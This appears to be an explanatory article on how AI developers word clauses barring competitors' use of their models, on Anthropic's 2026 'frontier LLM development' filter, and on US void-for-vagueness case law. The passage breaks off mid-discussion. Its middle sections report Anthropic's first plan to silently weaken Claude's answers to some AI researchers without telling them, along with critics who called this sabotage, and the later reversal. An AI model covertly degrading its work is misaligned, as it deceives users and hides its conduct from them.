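# How precisely must AI developers define prohibited uses of their models by competitors?

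## What do AI developers forbid competitors to do with their models?

Companies that develop large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell access to them, including to firms that build their own AI models. A use restriction is a term in a developer's contract or policy that forbids a way of using its model, such as writing malware. A competitor clause is a use restriction against building competing models, products or services. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all have one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run automated filters that block some requests about "frontier LLM development", which roughly means work on the most capable models. Customers have to work out what counts as competing from the few words in each clause, and the wording differs between developers.

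The contract that applies to customers depends on how they get access to a model. Many people use an app, where they type a question and read the answer. Businesses and programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its reply. Others buy from a reseller, which may be a large cloud company or a procurement firm such as Carahsoft, which supplies US government agencies. Anthropic puts its Free, Pro and Max plans under consumer terms, and its API, Team and Enterprise plans under commercial terms. Its programming tool Claude Code comes with both kinds of plan, so two engineers who use it for the same task may be bound by different competitor clauses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also do not cover direct use of Google Cloud.

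Developers begin building a model with pretraining, in which they adjust a new model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or can process medical records. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A rival sends the stronger model many questions and uses the questions and answers as training examples. The rival benefits from the work behind those answers without seeing the stronger model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

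A strong model can also help a rival that doesn't copy it. AI researchers spend much of their time writing training code, debugging failed runs, planning experiments and reading results. If a model does part of this work in minutes, a small team can try more ideas each week and use the ones that work in its next model.

### The clauses now in use

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of five providers (these four and the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and found that they varied substantially in strictness. Several of the documents have changed since. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has also changed its name. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses named the contracting company as X.AI LLC in May and as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI, by October.

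Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* carry no effective date, but ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, gives 17 June 2025. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. OpenAI's business contract, the Services Agreement, dates from 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post from that time on the company's community forum. ConductAtlas records a later version, effective 1 January 2026. The competitor clause of May 2025 appears word for word in the copy for US agencies that buy from OpenAI through Carahsoft, which carries a government approval dated 30 April 2026. SpaceXSI's Acceptable Use Policy (2026) has applied since 14 August, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, last updated on 27 October, add a separate restriction on training.

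| Developer and document | What the customer may not use | What the customer may not build with it | Competing with whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | the service | "a competing product or service", including competing AI models | not stated |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | the service | products or services, including "any" AI models | "our Services" |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | output | AI models | "OpenAI's products and services" |
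| Google, Gemini API terms | the service | models | "the Services (e.g., Gemini API or Google AI Studio)" |
| SpaceXSI, Acceptable Use Policy | the service or output | machine learning models, products or services | SpaceXSI, "directly or indirectly" |
| SpaceXSI, business terms | output | any AI system trained on it | no such test |

OpenAI restricts only the use of Output, its term for whatever the service returns in response to a customer's input, while Anthropic and Google restrict use of the whole service. The difference is smaller than it looks, because nearly everything a customer gets from a language model is output. Read literally, OpenAI's clause prohibits an engineer from pasting a fix suggested by OpenAI's model into the training code of a rival model. But the wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the clause prohibits only using Output as training data.

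Anthropic's consumer terms are ambiguous about model training. Anthropic bars commercial customers from training "competing AI models", but it forbids consumers to develop products or services that compete, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The words after "including" may only be examples, in which case the ban covers only competing models. They could also mean that Anthropic treats all model training as competition. A biology student on a Pro plan who asks Claude to help train a small program that counts cells in photographs would breach the terms only on the second reading.

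None of the four developers defines "compete" in the document that contains its clause. OpenAI's agreement ends with several dozen definitions, including "Batch" and "Start Date", but not "compete". Google does give two examples of the services it has in mind. SpaceXSI's clause covers competition with the company as a whole, which makes it considerably broader. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers list an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, among the company's services, so someone who used Grok to help build another encyclopedia would arguably be competing.

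Anthropic's business customers face this problem most directly. Anthropic invites them to use the service to power products they offer to their own customers, but a few paragraphs later forbids them to build a competing product. Anthropic sells a programming assistant, Claude Code, so a company that builds its own on the Claude API is using the service as Anthropic invites it to, but is quite possibly also breaking the ban. A customer can ask for approval, since the clause ends with "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", but it is unclear whether those words apply to competing products or only to reselling, the item just before them.

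SpaceXSI's business terms leave less room for argument but restrict more uses. A customer may not use Output to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless its order form allows it, whether or not the new system competes with anything. A retailer that wants to use labels from Grok to train a small program that sorts complaints therefore has to negotiate for a permission that OpenAI gives every business customer in advance. Google also forbids customers to train on any material from its search and maps features.

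### OpenAI's Permitted Exception

OpenAI calls that permission the "Permitted Exception", and it covers two uses of Output. Customers may use Output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the models are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". The contract gives embeddings and classifiers as examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that a computer can find similar texts; a classifier sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Customers may also use Output to "fine tune or customize models" that OpenAI provides, through its fine-tuning service or another service on its pricing page. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, already included both permissions in nearly the same words, within the competitor clause itself.

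An insurer might have an OpenAI model label 50,000 letters from policyholders, then train a small sorting program on the labels. The exception covers the program as long as the insurer keeps it in-house. If the insurer starts selling the program, it loses the exception but has not necessarily broken the contract, because the ban applies only to models that compete, and a program that sorts insurance letters may not compete with anything OpenAI sells. The exception is therefore a safe harbour, meaning that conduct within it is guaranteed not to count as a violation. Whether conduct outside it violates the ban depends on the meaning of "compete", which is undefined.

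The definition is not entirely precise either. A company that pretrains language models has to separate good web pages from bad ones before training, and it can train a classifier on OpenAI's output to do this. The classifier meets the exception's requirements because it organizes data and never leaves the company, yet its only purpose is to improve a competing model. The definition doesn't settle whether the exception covers only the classifier or also the language model trained on the pages it selects. This ambiguity matters most to the kind of rival that the clause is meant to restrict.

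### Copying, rival products and research help

A competitor may copy a developer's model through its outputs, build a product with it that takes away the developer's customers, or use it as a research assistant for frontier development. A prohibition worded to cover one of these uses well can miss another entirely.

Copying is the easiest prohibited use to describe. Suppose a start-up sends 500,000 questions to a stronger model and trains its own chatbot on the answers. All four developers have terms that cover this. SpaceXSI bans "distilling" by name, and Google separately forbids attempts to "extract or replicate" its models. SpaceXSI's business terms also ban training with Output, whether or not the start-up competes with SpaceXSI. But the training ban doesn't cover a firm that has Grok write the code for a rival chat app and runs the app on another company's model, because that firm doesn't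 train anything. SpaceXSI has to rely on its Acceptable Use Policy in that case.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ on rival products. Suppose a firm uses a developer's model to write a programming assistant, then sells the assistant to software teams and runs it on another company's freely downloadable model. If the developer is Anthropic, it can object under its commercial terms if the assistant competes with Claude Code. If the developer is OpenAI, its competitor clause gives it no grounds to object, no matter how many ChatGPT customers the firm wins over, because the clause is about developing AI models and the firm hasn't developed any.

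Research help is the hardest use for these clauses to cover. An engineer at a rival laboratory might ask a model why a pretraining run keeps failing and get a good answer, without adding anything from the exchange to the training data. Google's clause covers this request because the engineer is using the service to develop a competing model. SpaceXSI's ban on training with Output probably does not, because the engineer follows the model's advice but does not train on it. If the engineer worked at a university or state laboratory that sells nothing, the answer would help the research just as much, but it would be hard to identify anyone the laboratory competes with.

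A test of competition therefore poorly suits a developer worried about the spread of frontier development. It may exempt a government laboratory but restrict a two-person company with a rival note-taking app. To restrict frontier research regardless of who does it, a developer would have to describe that research, and the competitor clauses contain no such description.

### Enforcement and notice

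A developer that suspects a breach can bring a contract claim, suspend the account or have a classifier block the request. The contract claim is slow and, for Anthropic, worth little money. Anthropic sends disputes with business customers to private arbitration, bars both sides from recovering lost profits, and limits damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a rival spent $40,000 on API calls and used them to build a successful model, Anthropic could recover about $40,000 for its own loss. It could still seek an order that the rival stop. OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer who breaches the restrictions, but a twelve-month cap still applies unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI lifts its cap for breaches of the Acceptable Use Policy, which contains its competitor clause. All this assumes that the clauses are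 enforceable, which is a separate legal question.

Suspension is faster because a developer need not convince an arbitrator first. Anthropic may suspend a business customer when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the competitor clause, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. SpaceXSI normally has to give a business at least two working days to fix the problem before suspending its account. US agencies that buy through Carahsoft have even more protection. Their contract with OpenAI contains the same competitor clause as everyone else's, but OpenAI may not suspend them for breaching it. It may suspend them only where the law requires it or in a "Security Emergency", and it must keep providing the service while a dispute is pending.

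In enforcement, a classifier is an automated filter that decides whether a request falls in a restricted category. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, distinguishes policies on what users may do from policies on what the model itself may do, and treats such filters as a way to apply the rules for users to the model. The contracts allow such filtering. For example, SpaceXSI may "throttle or block specific Inputs or Outputs" without prior notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken its rules. A developer can also pass the flagged request to a less capable model, known as a fallback.

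A filter of this sort acts before anyone has argued about the contract, and often with less information. Whether a new model competes with Claude depends on who the customer is and what it plans to sell, and little of that shows in a request to speed up a piece of training code. Permitted and prohibited requests can look identical, and a customer may have no way to foresee that the classifier will flag a permitted one.

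Fair notice is the principle that people must be able to learn what is forbidden before they act. Notice of a decision means telling a customer that the developer has applied a restriction to them, and why. Contracts mostly cover notice of decisions. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, and it must give 30 days' notice "detailing the nature of the breach" before ending a contract for breach. It can also end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice and no explanation. In its earlier business terms, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to warn customers and let them resolve the problem before it suspended them. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI still aims to warn them first but may skip the warning where that is reasonably necessary. Consumers get less notice. SpaceXSI may close an individual's account without any, though the individual may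 appeal by email.

Fair notice requires that customers see the text in time and understand it. Developers do reasonably well on timing. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms normally take effect 30 days after posting, and Anthropic offers email alerts about them. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' warning of updates it judges material, unless the law requires it to move sooner. Developers do less well on clarity, and a good explanation cannot make up for that once the customer has built the product. SpaceXSI's business customers can read in advance that they may not train on Output, but may still find a request blocked without warning. Anthropic's customers can expect a detailed letter if the company ends their contract for building a competing product, but they have no definition of "competing" to consult before they start.

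## What happened when Anthropic blocked work on frontier models?

Anthropic's competitor clauses do not describe frontier research, but in June 2026 the company published a short description of it for a filter. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model open to the general public, with automated checks for requests it considered too risky. One restricted category was "frontier LLM development". Anthropic explained the category with three examples and at first planned to enforce it without telling the people affected. Within about two days it decided to tell them, but it kept the category.

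### The safeguard Anthropic first announced

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 listed classifiers for three topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. The announcement left out a fourth category, as a critic noted the next day in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026).

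Anthropic disclosed that category on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted most of the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic said it would make Claude less effective at requests "targeting frontier LLM development". It gave as examples pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a new model), the infrastructure for distributed training (which splits training across many chips, often thousands), and the design of ML accelerators (chips built to speed up machine learning).

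Anthropic named several ways to weaken the answers. It could change the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It could add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations toward or away from a behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour. The researcher would still get an answer from Fable 5, but it would be worse, and they would have no reliable way to tell. Fortune (2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both wrongly described a silent switch to a weaker model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out. Engadget also listed debugging AI code as a restricted task, which goes well beyond Anthropic's examples.

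Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the first figure correctly but not the second, which matters more to an AI laboratory. If the affected organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, 0.03% of all traffic would be roughly 30% of theirs. If they sent ten times the average, it would be about 3%. The estimate is therefore compatible with almost no customers ever triggering the safeguard and a few triggering it every day. In the passage, Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at either figure.

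### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. On Wednesday 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson apologized, telling Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* dates the announcement to late that evening. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in its *System Card* (2026) and listed the change among the corrections at the front.

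| | Original, 9 June | Revised, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "frontier LLM development" | "frontier LLM development", which the classifiers "narrowly target" |
| Examples | pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, ML accelerator design | the same |
| Effect on a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | another model answers, or the user gets a refusal |
| What the user sees in the app | no notice | a notice naming the model that answered, at first Opus 4.8 |
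| What the customer sees in the API | no notice | a refusal with a reason and a category label, unless the customer has set up a fallback |
| Work that Anthropic expected to leave alone | "the vast majority of coding work" | "the vast majority of AI development or research" |
| Estimated reach | about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | no figure |

Since the revision, customers get notice of a decision after they send a request, so an engineer whose question about a training run goes to Opus 4.8 knows that it did and can complain. Fair notice improved much less, because the engineer still has only the category's name and three examples to go by before sending the question.

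Anthropic's new promise about scope is more useful to AI researchers than the old one. Most programmers never work on training runs, so a safeguard could affect nearly all AI research without affecting most coding work. But Anthropic also withdrew its estimate of affected traffic and warned that the visible version of the safeguard would mistakenly flag more harmless requests.

API customers were given a second definition. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, uses the label "frontier_llm" for these refusals and applies it to requests that "could assist the development of competing AI models". This is the test from the competitor clause in the commercial terms, which the guide cites. The system card describes frontier work and links to the consumer terms. The two descriptions overlap, but a test based on competition can include a small chatbot company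 far from the frontier and exclude a university group that designs training chips. The word "could" also makes the test broad, since almost any help with machine learning could assist a competitor. Anthropic added that harmless machine learning work may trigger the label too.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. In the system card, it cited the "Acceleration dynamics" section of its February 2026 Risk Report and repeated a concern from it that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also worried about the overall pace of AI development, but admitted that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. In the original passage, but not the revised one, Anthropic also gave as a reason that recent models could accelerate their own development.

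Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers and engineers, especially senior ones, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz saw a tension between this assessment and the restriction. The two are compatible, because the threshold in Anthropic's risk policy is very high and a model well short of it can still save a rival laboratory weeks of work. But Anthropic published no measurement of how much Fable 5 would help such a rival, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the restriction was proportionate.

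The other stated reason was enforcement. Anthropic's terms already prohibited building competing models with Claude, but contracts mainly restrain people who intend to keep them. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to Zvi, it later clarified that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. This explains why Anthropic chose a filter based on the task. A hostile laboratory that hides its identity behind a new account still can't easily get help with a training cluster without describing it. The drawback is that an honest researcher with the same problem has to describe it in much the same way.

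The safety reason and the contract reason also apply to different developers. A rival with excellent safeguards that uses Claude to build a competing chatbot breaches the terms, but it isn't the kind of developer that the Risk Report describes. Anthropic gave both reasons for one category and did not say which takes priority when they conflict. A heading in the revised card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards", which did not help Anthropic persuade people who suspected a commercial motive.

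*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a technical reason for keeping the safeguard secret. Anthropic argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so developers have to spend time making it more robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower, and that it could release it sooner with very few mistaken flags. It also conceded that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

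### What the critics objected to

The critics objected to the secrecy, the restriction itself and its unclear boundary, often in the same post. Anthropic's reversal addressed the secrecy but left the other two complaints mostly unaddressed.

Critics objected most sharply to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade help with ML research without telling the user, Engadget reported. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want from it. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict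 with Anthropic's goals.

Users who see a mistaken block can report it, and such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more accurate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that an invisible safeguard cuts off these reports, and that Anthropic could widen the safeguard without outsiders clearly noticing. Zvi added that anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, so suspicion would spread much further than the safeguard itself. He therefore thought a visible filter would do less damage, even if it triggered ten times as often.

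The secrecy was more awkward because Anthropic's system card examined the risk that a misaligned model would undermine research at other well-funded AI developers. Under the original safeguard, Anthropic would have deliberately made its model do worse work for some of those developers. Withholding help is milder than sabotage, but a user who saw only a poor answer would struggle to tell which had happened.

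Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself because of the power it gave Anthropic, which could use the best model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else. Fortune reported that he proposed the reverse, with the laboratory that has the top model agreeing not to use it for frontier work and everyone else having access, so that the frontier would not advance. This would work only while that laboratory stays in the lead, because a rival could use Fable 5 to catch up and then go further with its own model, unless it accepted the same limit. Howard's point about the imbalance is better supported, since Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 in their own research and the system card includes examples.

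Ball told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", in a post that Goldman quoted. Willison welcomed the reversal but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop the category entirely. In Interconnects, Lambert accused Anthropic of entrenching its lead. He also asked why it had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology, and said that treating all the categories alike would have been easier to support. After Anthropic did so, he credited the company for the quick change but wrote that this had not fully repaired the broken trust.

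The restriction also had defenders. Zvi thought it reasonable for Anthropic to keep its product from helping rivals build competing models, whether the motive was safety, business or both. By his account, Ball also came to regard the remaining safeguards as crude but basically necessary. Zvi compared Fable 5 with the alternative of using Opus 4.8 for everything, and by that standard an occasional switch to Opus 4.8 is a small loss. That comparison will not satisfy a laboratory that does mostly frontier work, because it pays for Fable 5 and may seldom get it for the tasks it cares about.

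Of the three complaints, the unclear boundary got the least attention, but the reversal also did the least to fix it. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the critic called the line between frontier LLM development and other AI research "extremely blurry" and reported that friends in safety research could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, asked sarcastically whether people working on AI for cancer would now get worse help. Under Anthropic's wording, that depends on whether the project trains a large enough model, and Anthropic did not specify how large.

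When the switch is visible, people can at least find out which tasks trigger it. One reader commented under the same post that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 during an attempt to correct the mathematics in a published ML preprint, a task that doesn't resemble any of the three examples. The work was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

### The category since June

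Anthropic still applies the category to its newest models. Its support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and describes the category as "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". Anthropic still lists distributed training infrastructure and ML accelerator design as examples, but has replaced pretraining pipelines with "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip as fast as possible. The previous version of the page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, already had the new list, so Anthropic made the change before it added Fable 5.2.

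The restriction has spread beyond the Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for "a small set of capabilities" such as kernel development for certain ML accelerators. Opus 5 has no classifiers for this category and now answers the flagged requests from both Opus 5.5 and the Fable models. Anthropic used the same arrangement when it benchmarked Opus 5.5 for the model's announcement, with Opus 5 completing any tasks that the classifiers flagged as frontier LLM development.

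It is unclear whether the category itself has become narrower. The phrases "narrow set" and "small set" suggest that it has, and pretraining pipelines are no longer on the list. But Anthropic introduces the list with "such as", so it may now permit work on pretraining pipelines or may only have chosen other examples. The new example is also hard to apply because Anthropic does not name the non-standard chips. An engineer who writes a kernel for one of Google's chips has to send the request to find out whether it counts. In the current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the "frontier_llm" label still covers any request that "could help with the development of competing AI models", so by that definition the category has not narrowed since June.

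The category also has no obvious place in Anthropic's documents. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has no section on it, whereas the Fable 5 card had a section on that model's new safeguards. Customers have to look for the current description in the support pages and the programmers' guide, which Anthropic can revise as it adjusts the classifiers.

In June, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that arrived before any output, but it now charges for those labelled "frontier_llm". It says the charge will disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and is justified because few requests are flagged by mistake. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document the customer did not write can trigger a block. Cybersecurity and life-science organizations can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's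 verification programmes, but its support page mentions no such programme for AI research. A researcher whose work keeps triggering the classifiers can send feedback or use a less capable model.

That last option seems inconsistent with the contract. Anthropic says it issues a "frontier_llm" refusal because the request could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict on every Claude model. Yet it also explains to programmers how to resend a refused request automatically to Opus 5, which will answer it. An engineer can therefore get help with a task that Anthropic has just labelled a possible breach. The filter limits how capable a model people can use for frontier work, while the contract forbids competing use of any Claude model. An answer from a Claude model therefore doesn't mean that the contract permits the request.

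It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has adopted a similar block, which either could use to enforce its competitor clause. In June, Understanding AI judged Fable 5's safety filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, but it was assessing all the filters together, including a biology filter that had reacted to the question "What is protein?". If either company invisibly weakened its models' answers, as Anthropic first planned to do, customers would struggle to find out unless the company told them.

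## When does a court find a prohibition too vague?

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts refuse to enforce a law if people cannot work out what it forbids, because the Constitution does not let the government take life, liberty or property without due process of law. *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (2019) traces the doctrine to the early twentieth century, when litigants first used it to attack economic regulations. The doctrine limits governments, and whether it also applies to a private company's terms is a separate question. But the cases show how judges distinguish an acceptably loose phrase from one that is too vague, and the phrase "frontier LLM development" raises the same question.

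### Vague, ambiguous, general and overbroad

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's settled meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A word is vague if it has such doubtful cases. Almost every general word has some, so a court has to decide how much vagueness is too much.

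Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct meanings. For example, a sentence in Anthropic's consumer terms can be read as banning either all model training or only the training of competing models. Anthropic could fix that sentence by choosing one meaning, but that wouldn't fix "compete", which has a single meaning whose scope is unclear.

A general law isn't necessarily vague. A ban on bringing any object heavier than one gram into a park would be absurdly over-inclusive, but it would leave little doubt about what it covered. US lawyers call a law overbroad when it covers a substantial amount of conduct that the Constitution protects, such as speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), a case about drug paraphernalia, the U.S. Supreme Court said that if a state court read the local ordinance as a ban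 on selling all pipes, a seller of corncob pipes could object that the ban went further than its drafters intended, but not that it was unclear.

Critics of Anthropic's filter complained that it might block harmless research and that they couldn't tell what it would block. Banning all machine learning work would make it clear what was blocked, but it would block much more harmless research.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

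The Supreme Court set out the reasons for the doctrine in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People need a reasonable chance to know what a law prohibits so they can obey it. Police, judges and juries need a standard to apply, or they will end up making policy case by case, perhaps unfairly. The Court added that when a vague law touches on speech, people also avoid speech that the law permits, though how much they do so is an empirical question. Courts therefore demand more precision from laws that affect speech.

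Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, where a city ordinance prohibited wilfully making a "noise or diversion" that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Court called the vagueness question close but upheld the ordinance. Its words were loose, but the school setting narrowed their meaning, since the city had to show that someone had deliberately interfered with normal school activity. Illinois courts had also read similar words in a Chicago ordinance as covering only imminent trouble. "We can never expect mathematical certainty from our language," the Court wrote. It struck down a second, much more precise Rockford ordinance against picketing within 150 feet of a school, because that ordinance exempted labour disputes and so treated similar pickets unequally.

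Oklahoma's wage law had failed for lack of notice half a century earlier. The state required its contractors to pay workers at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the job. Violations carried a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail, and each day counted as a new offence. The state labour commissioner told a company building bridges near the town of Cleveland that it paid labourers $3.20 a day when the current rate was $3.60, but the commissioner's survey had found daily rates from $3.00 to $4.05.

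In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Court held that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at the meaning of such a law. There was no single current rate, and rates changed over time. "Locality" could mean an area measured in yards or in miles, so the company didn't know whose wages to compare with its own. Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed only with the result, on the narrower ground that the company had not broken the law by any measure available near Cleveland.

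In *Connally*, the Court also explained why other loosely worded laws had survived. Some used technical words that the people affected understood. Others used words whose meaning earlier court decisions had settled, even if applying them involved a question of degree. The Court put the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, in this second group, having held in 1913 that it was clear enough to support criminal charges. Sipe (2022), in *The Sherman Act and Avoiding Void-for-Vagueness*, argues that the Act could not survive a challenge under today's doctrine, partly because judges have kept its ambiguities alive. But past challenges failed, so American competition law has applied a very loose standard for more than a century. This makes it harder to argue that an undefined word like "compete" is too vague in itself.

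Some prohibitions are too vague because they set no standard at all. Cincinnati made it a crime for three or more people on a sidewalk to behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court found this ordinance both vague and overbroad. Different things annoy different people, so nobody on the sidewalk could know how to comply. The Court distinguished this from an imprecise standard that people can still understand, which may be valid.

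A phrase may also be too vague because it lets the police decide what it requires. California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to identify themselves on request, and its courts took this to mean "credible and reliable" identification. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years. At the Supreme Court, the state's lawyers explained that a jogger without papers might satisfy one officer by giving a name and address, while another officer might ask about the jogger's route. The Court struck the law down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) and said that, in the vagueness doctrine, guidelines for enforcement are more important than notice to citizens.

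To stop street gangs from intimidating residents, Chicago let police break up groups that included a suspected gang member. The ordinance applied to people who "remain in any one place with no apparent purpose". In three years, police issued over 89,000 orders to disperse and arrested over 42,000 people. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court held the ordinance void because it left officers almost free to decide who had no apparent purpose. The ordinance also missed much of the conduct that had worried the city, because a gang visibly guarding its territory had an obvious purpose. The police department's internal rules limited enforcement to certain areas, but the city kept those areas secret, and the Court did not accept that the rules fixed the vagueness.

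The city also argued that everyone had notice, since people could be punished only after they ignored an order to move on. Justice Stevens, writing on this point for only three of the nine justices, replied that the order came too late for people to know beforehand what was prohibited. A government that ran a filter like Anthropic's and announced each block would face the same objection.

The Supreme Court also decided *FCC v. Fox* (2012) on timing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricts "indecent" material in broadcasts. In 2001 it advised broadcasters that it would consider whether a programme dwelt on such material or repeated it at length. In 2004 it announced that a single swear word could be enough, then applied the stricter policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. A federal appeals court found the whole policy unconstitutionally vague. *Second Circuit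 Strikes Down the FCC's Indecency Policy as Void for Vagueness* (Harvard Law Review, 2011) examines that ruling. The Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters on the narrower ground that they had no fair notice of the stricter policy when the programmes aired. It did not decide whether the FCC could use the policy in future.

### When a clear example is not enough

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for illegal gun possession by people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony included crimes that involve a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the earlier crime and estimate how risky that was, without considering what the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court had tried to interpret these words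 in four previous cases before it declared them void for vagueness.

The Court rejected the idea that a vague law is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it. It found this law too vague because the law applied an uncertain standard of risk to an imaginary crime. The Court did not object in general to laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

The same problem arose in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), when the government tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions. Immigration law allowed deportation for a felony that by its nature involved a "substantial risk" of physical force. The government argued for a weaker vagueness test because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices said deportation is severe enough to require the criminal test. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote against the law, questioned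 why civil laws in general should face a weaker test. He pointed out that civil penalties can take away a person's home, professional licence or freedom, and may do more damage than many criminal ones. No other justice joined his opinion.

It is hard to predict how a court would treat a new law. *Vagueness as Impossibility* notes that judges and commentators have criticized the vagueness doctrine as unclear, and that Justice Thomas doubts it has any basis in the Constitution. Outcomes are more predictable for business regulation. McCarl (2014) observed that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic rules, even when breaking the rules is a crime.

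### Why businesses get looser wording

The modern explanation comes from *Hoffman Estates*. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Shops had to record buyers' names and addresses for the police, and could be fined up to $500 for each day of a violation. Under short guidelines added by the village attorney, shops could display white cigarette paper without a licence but needed one for certain colourful papers and for roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette. Whether a pipe required a licence depended partly on what was displayed near it.

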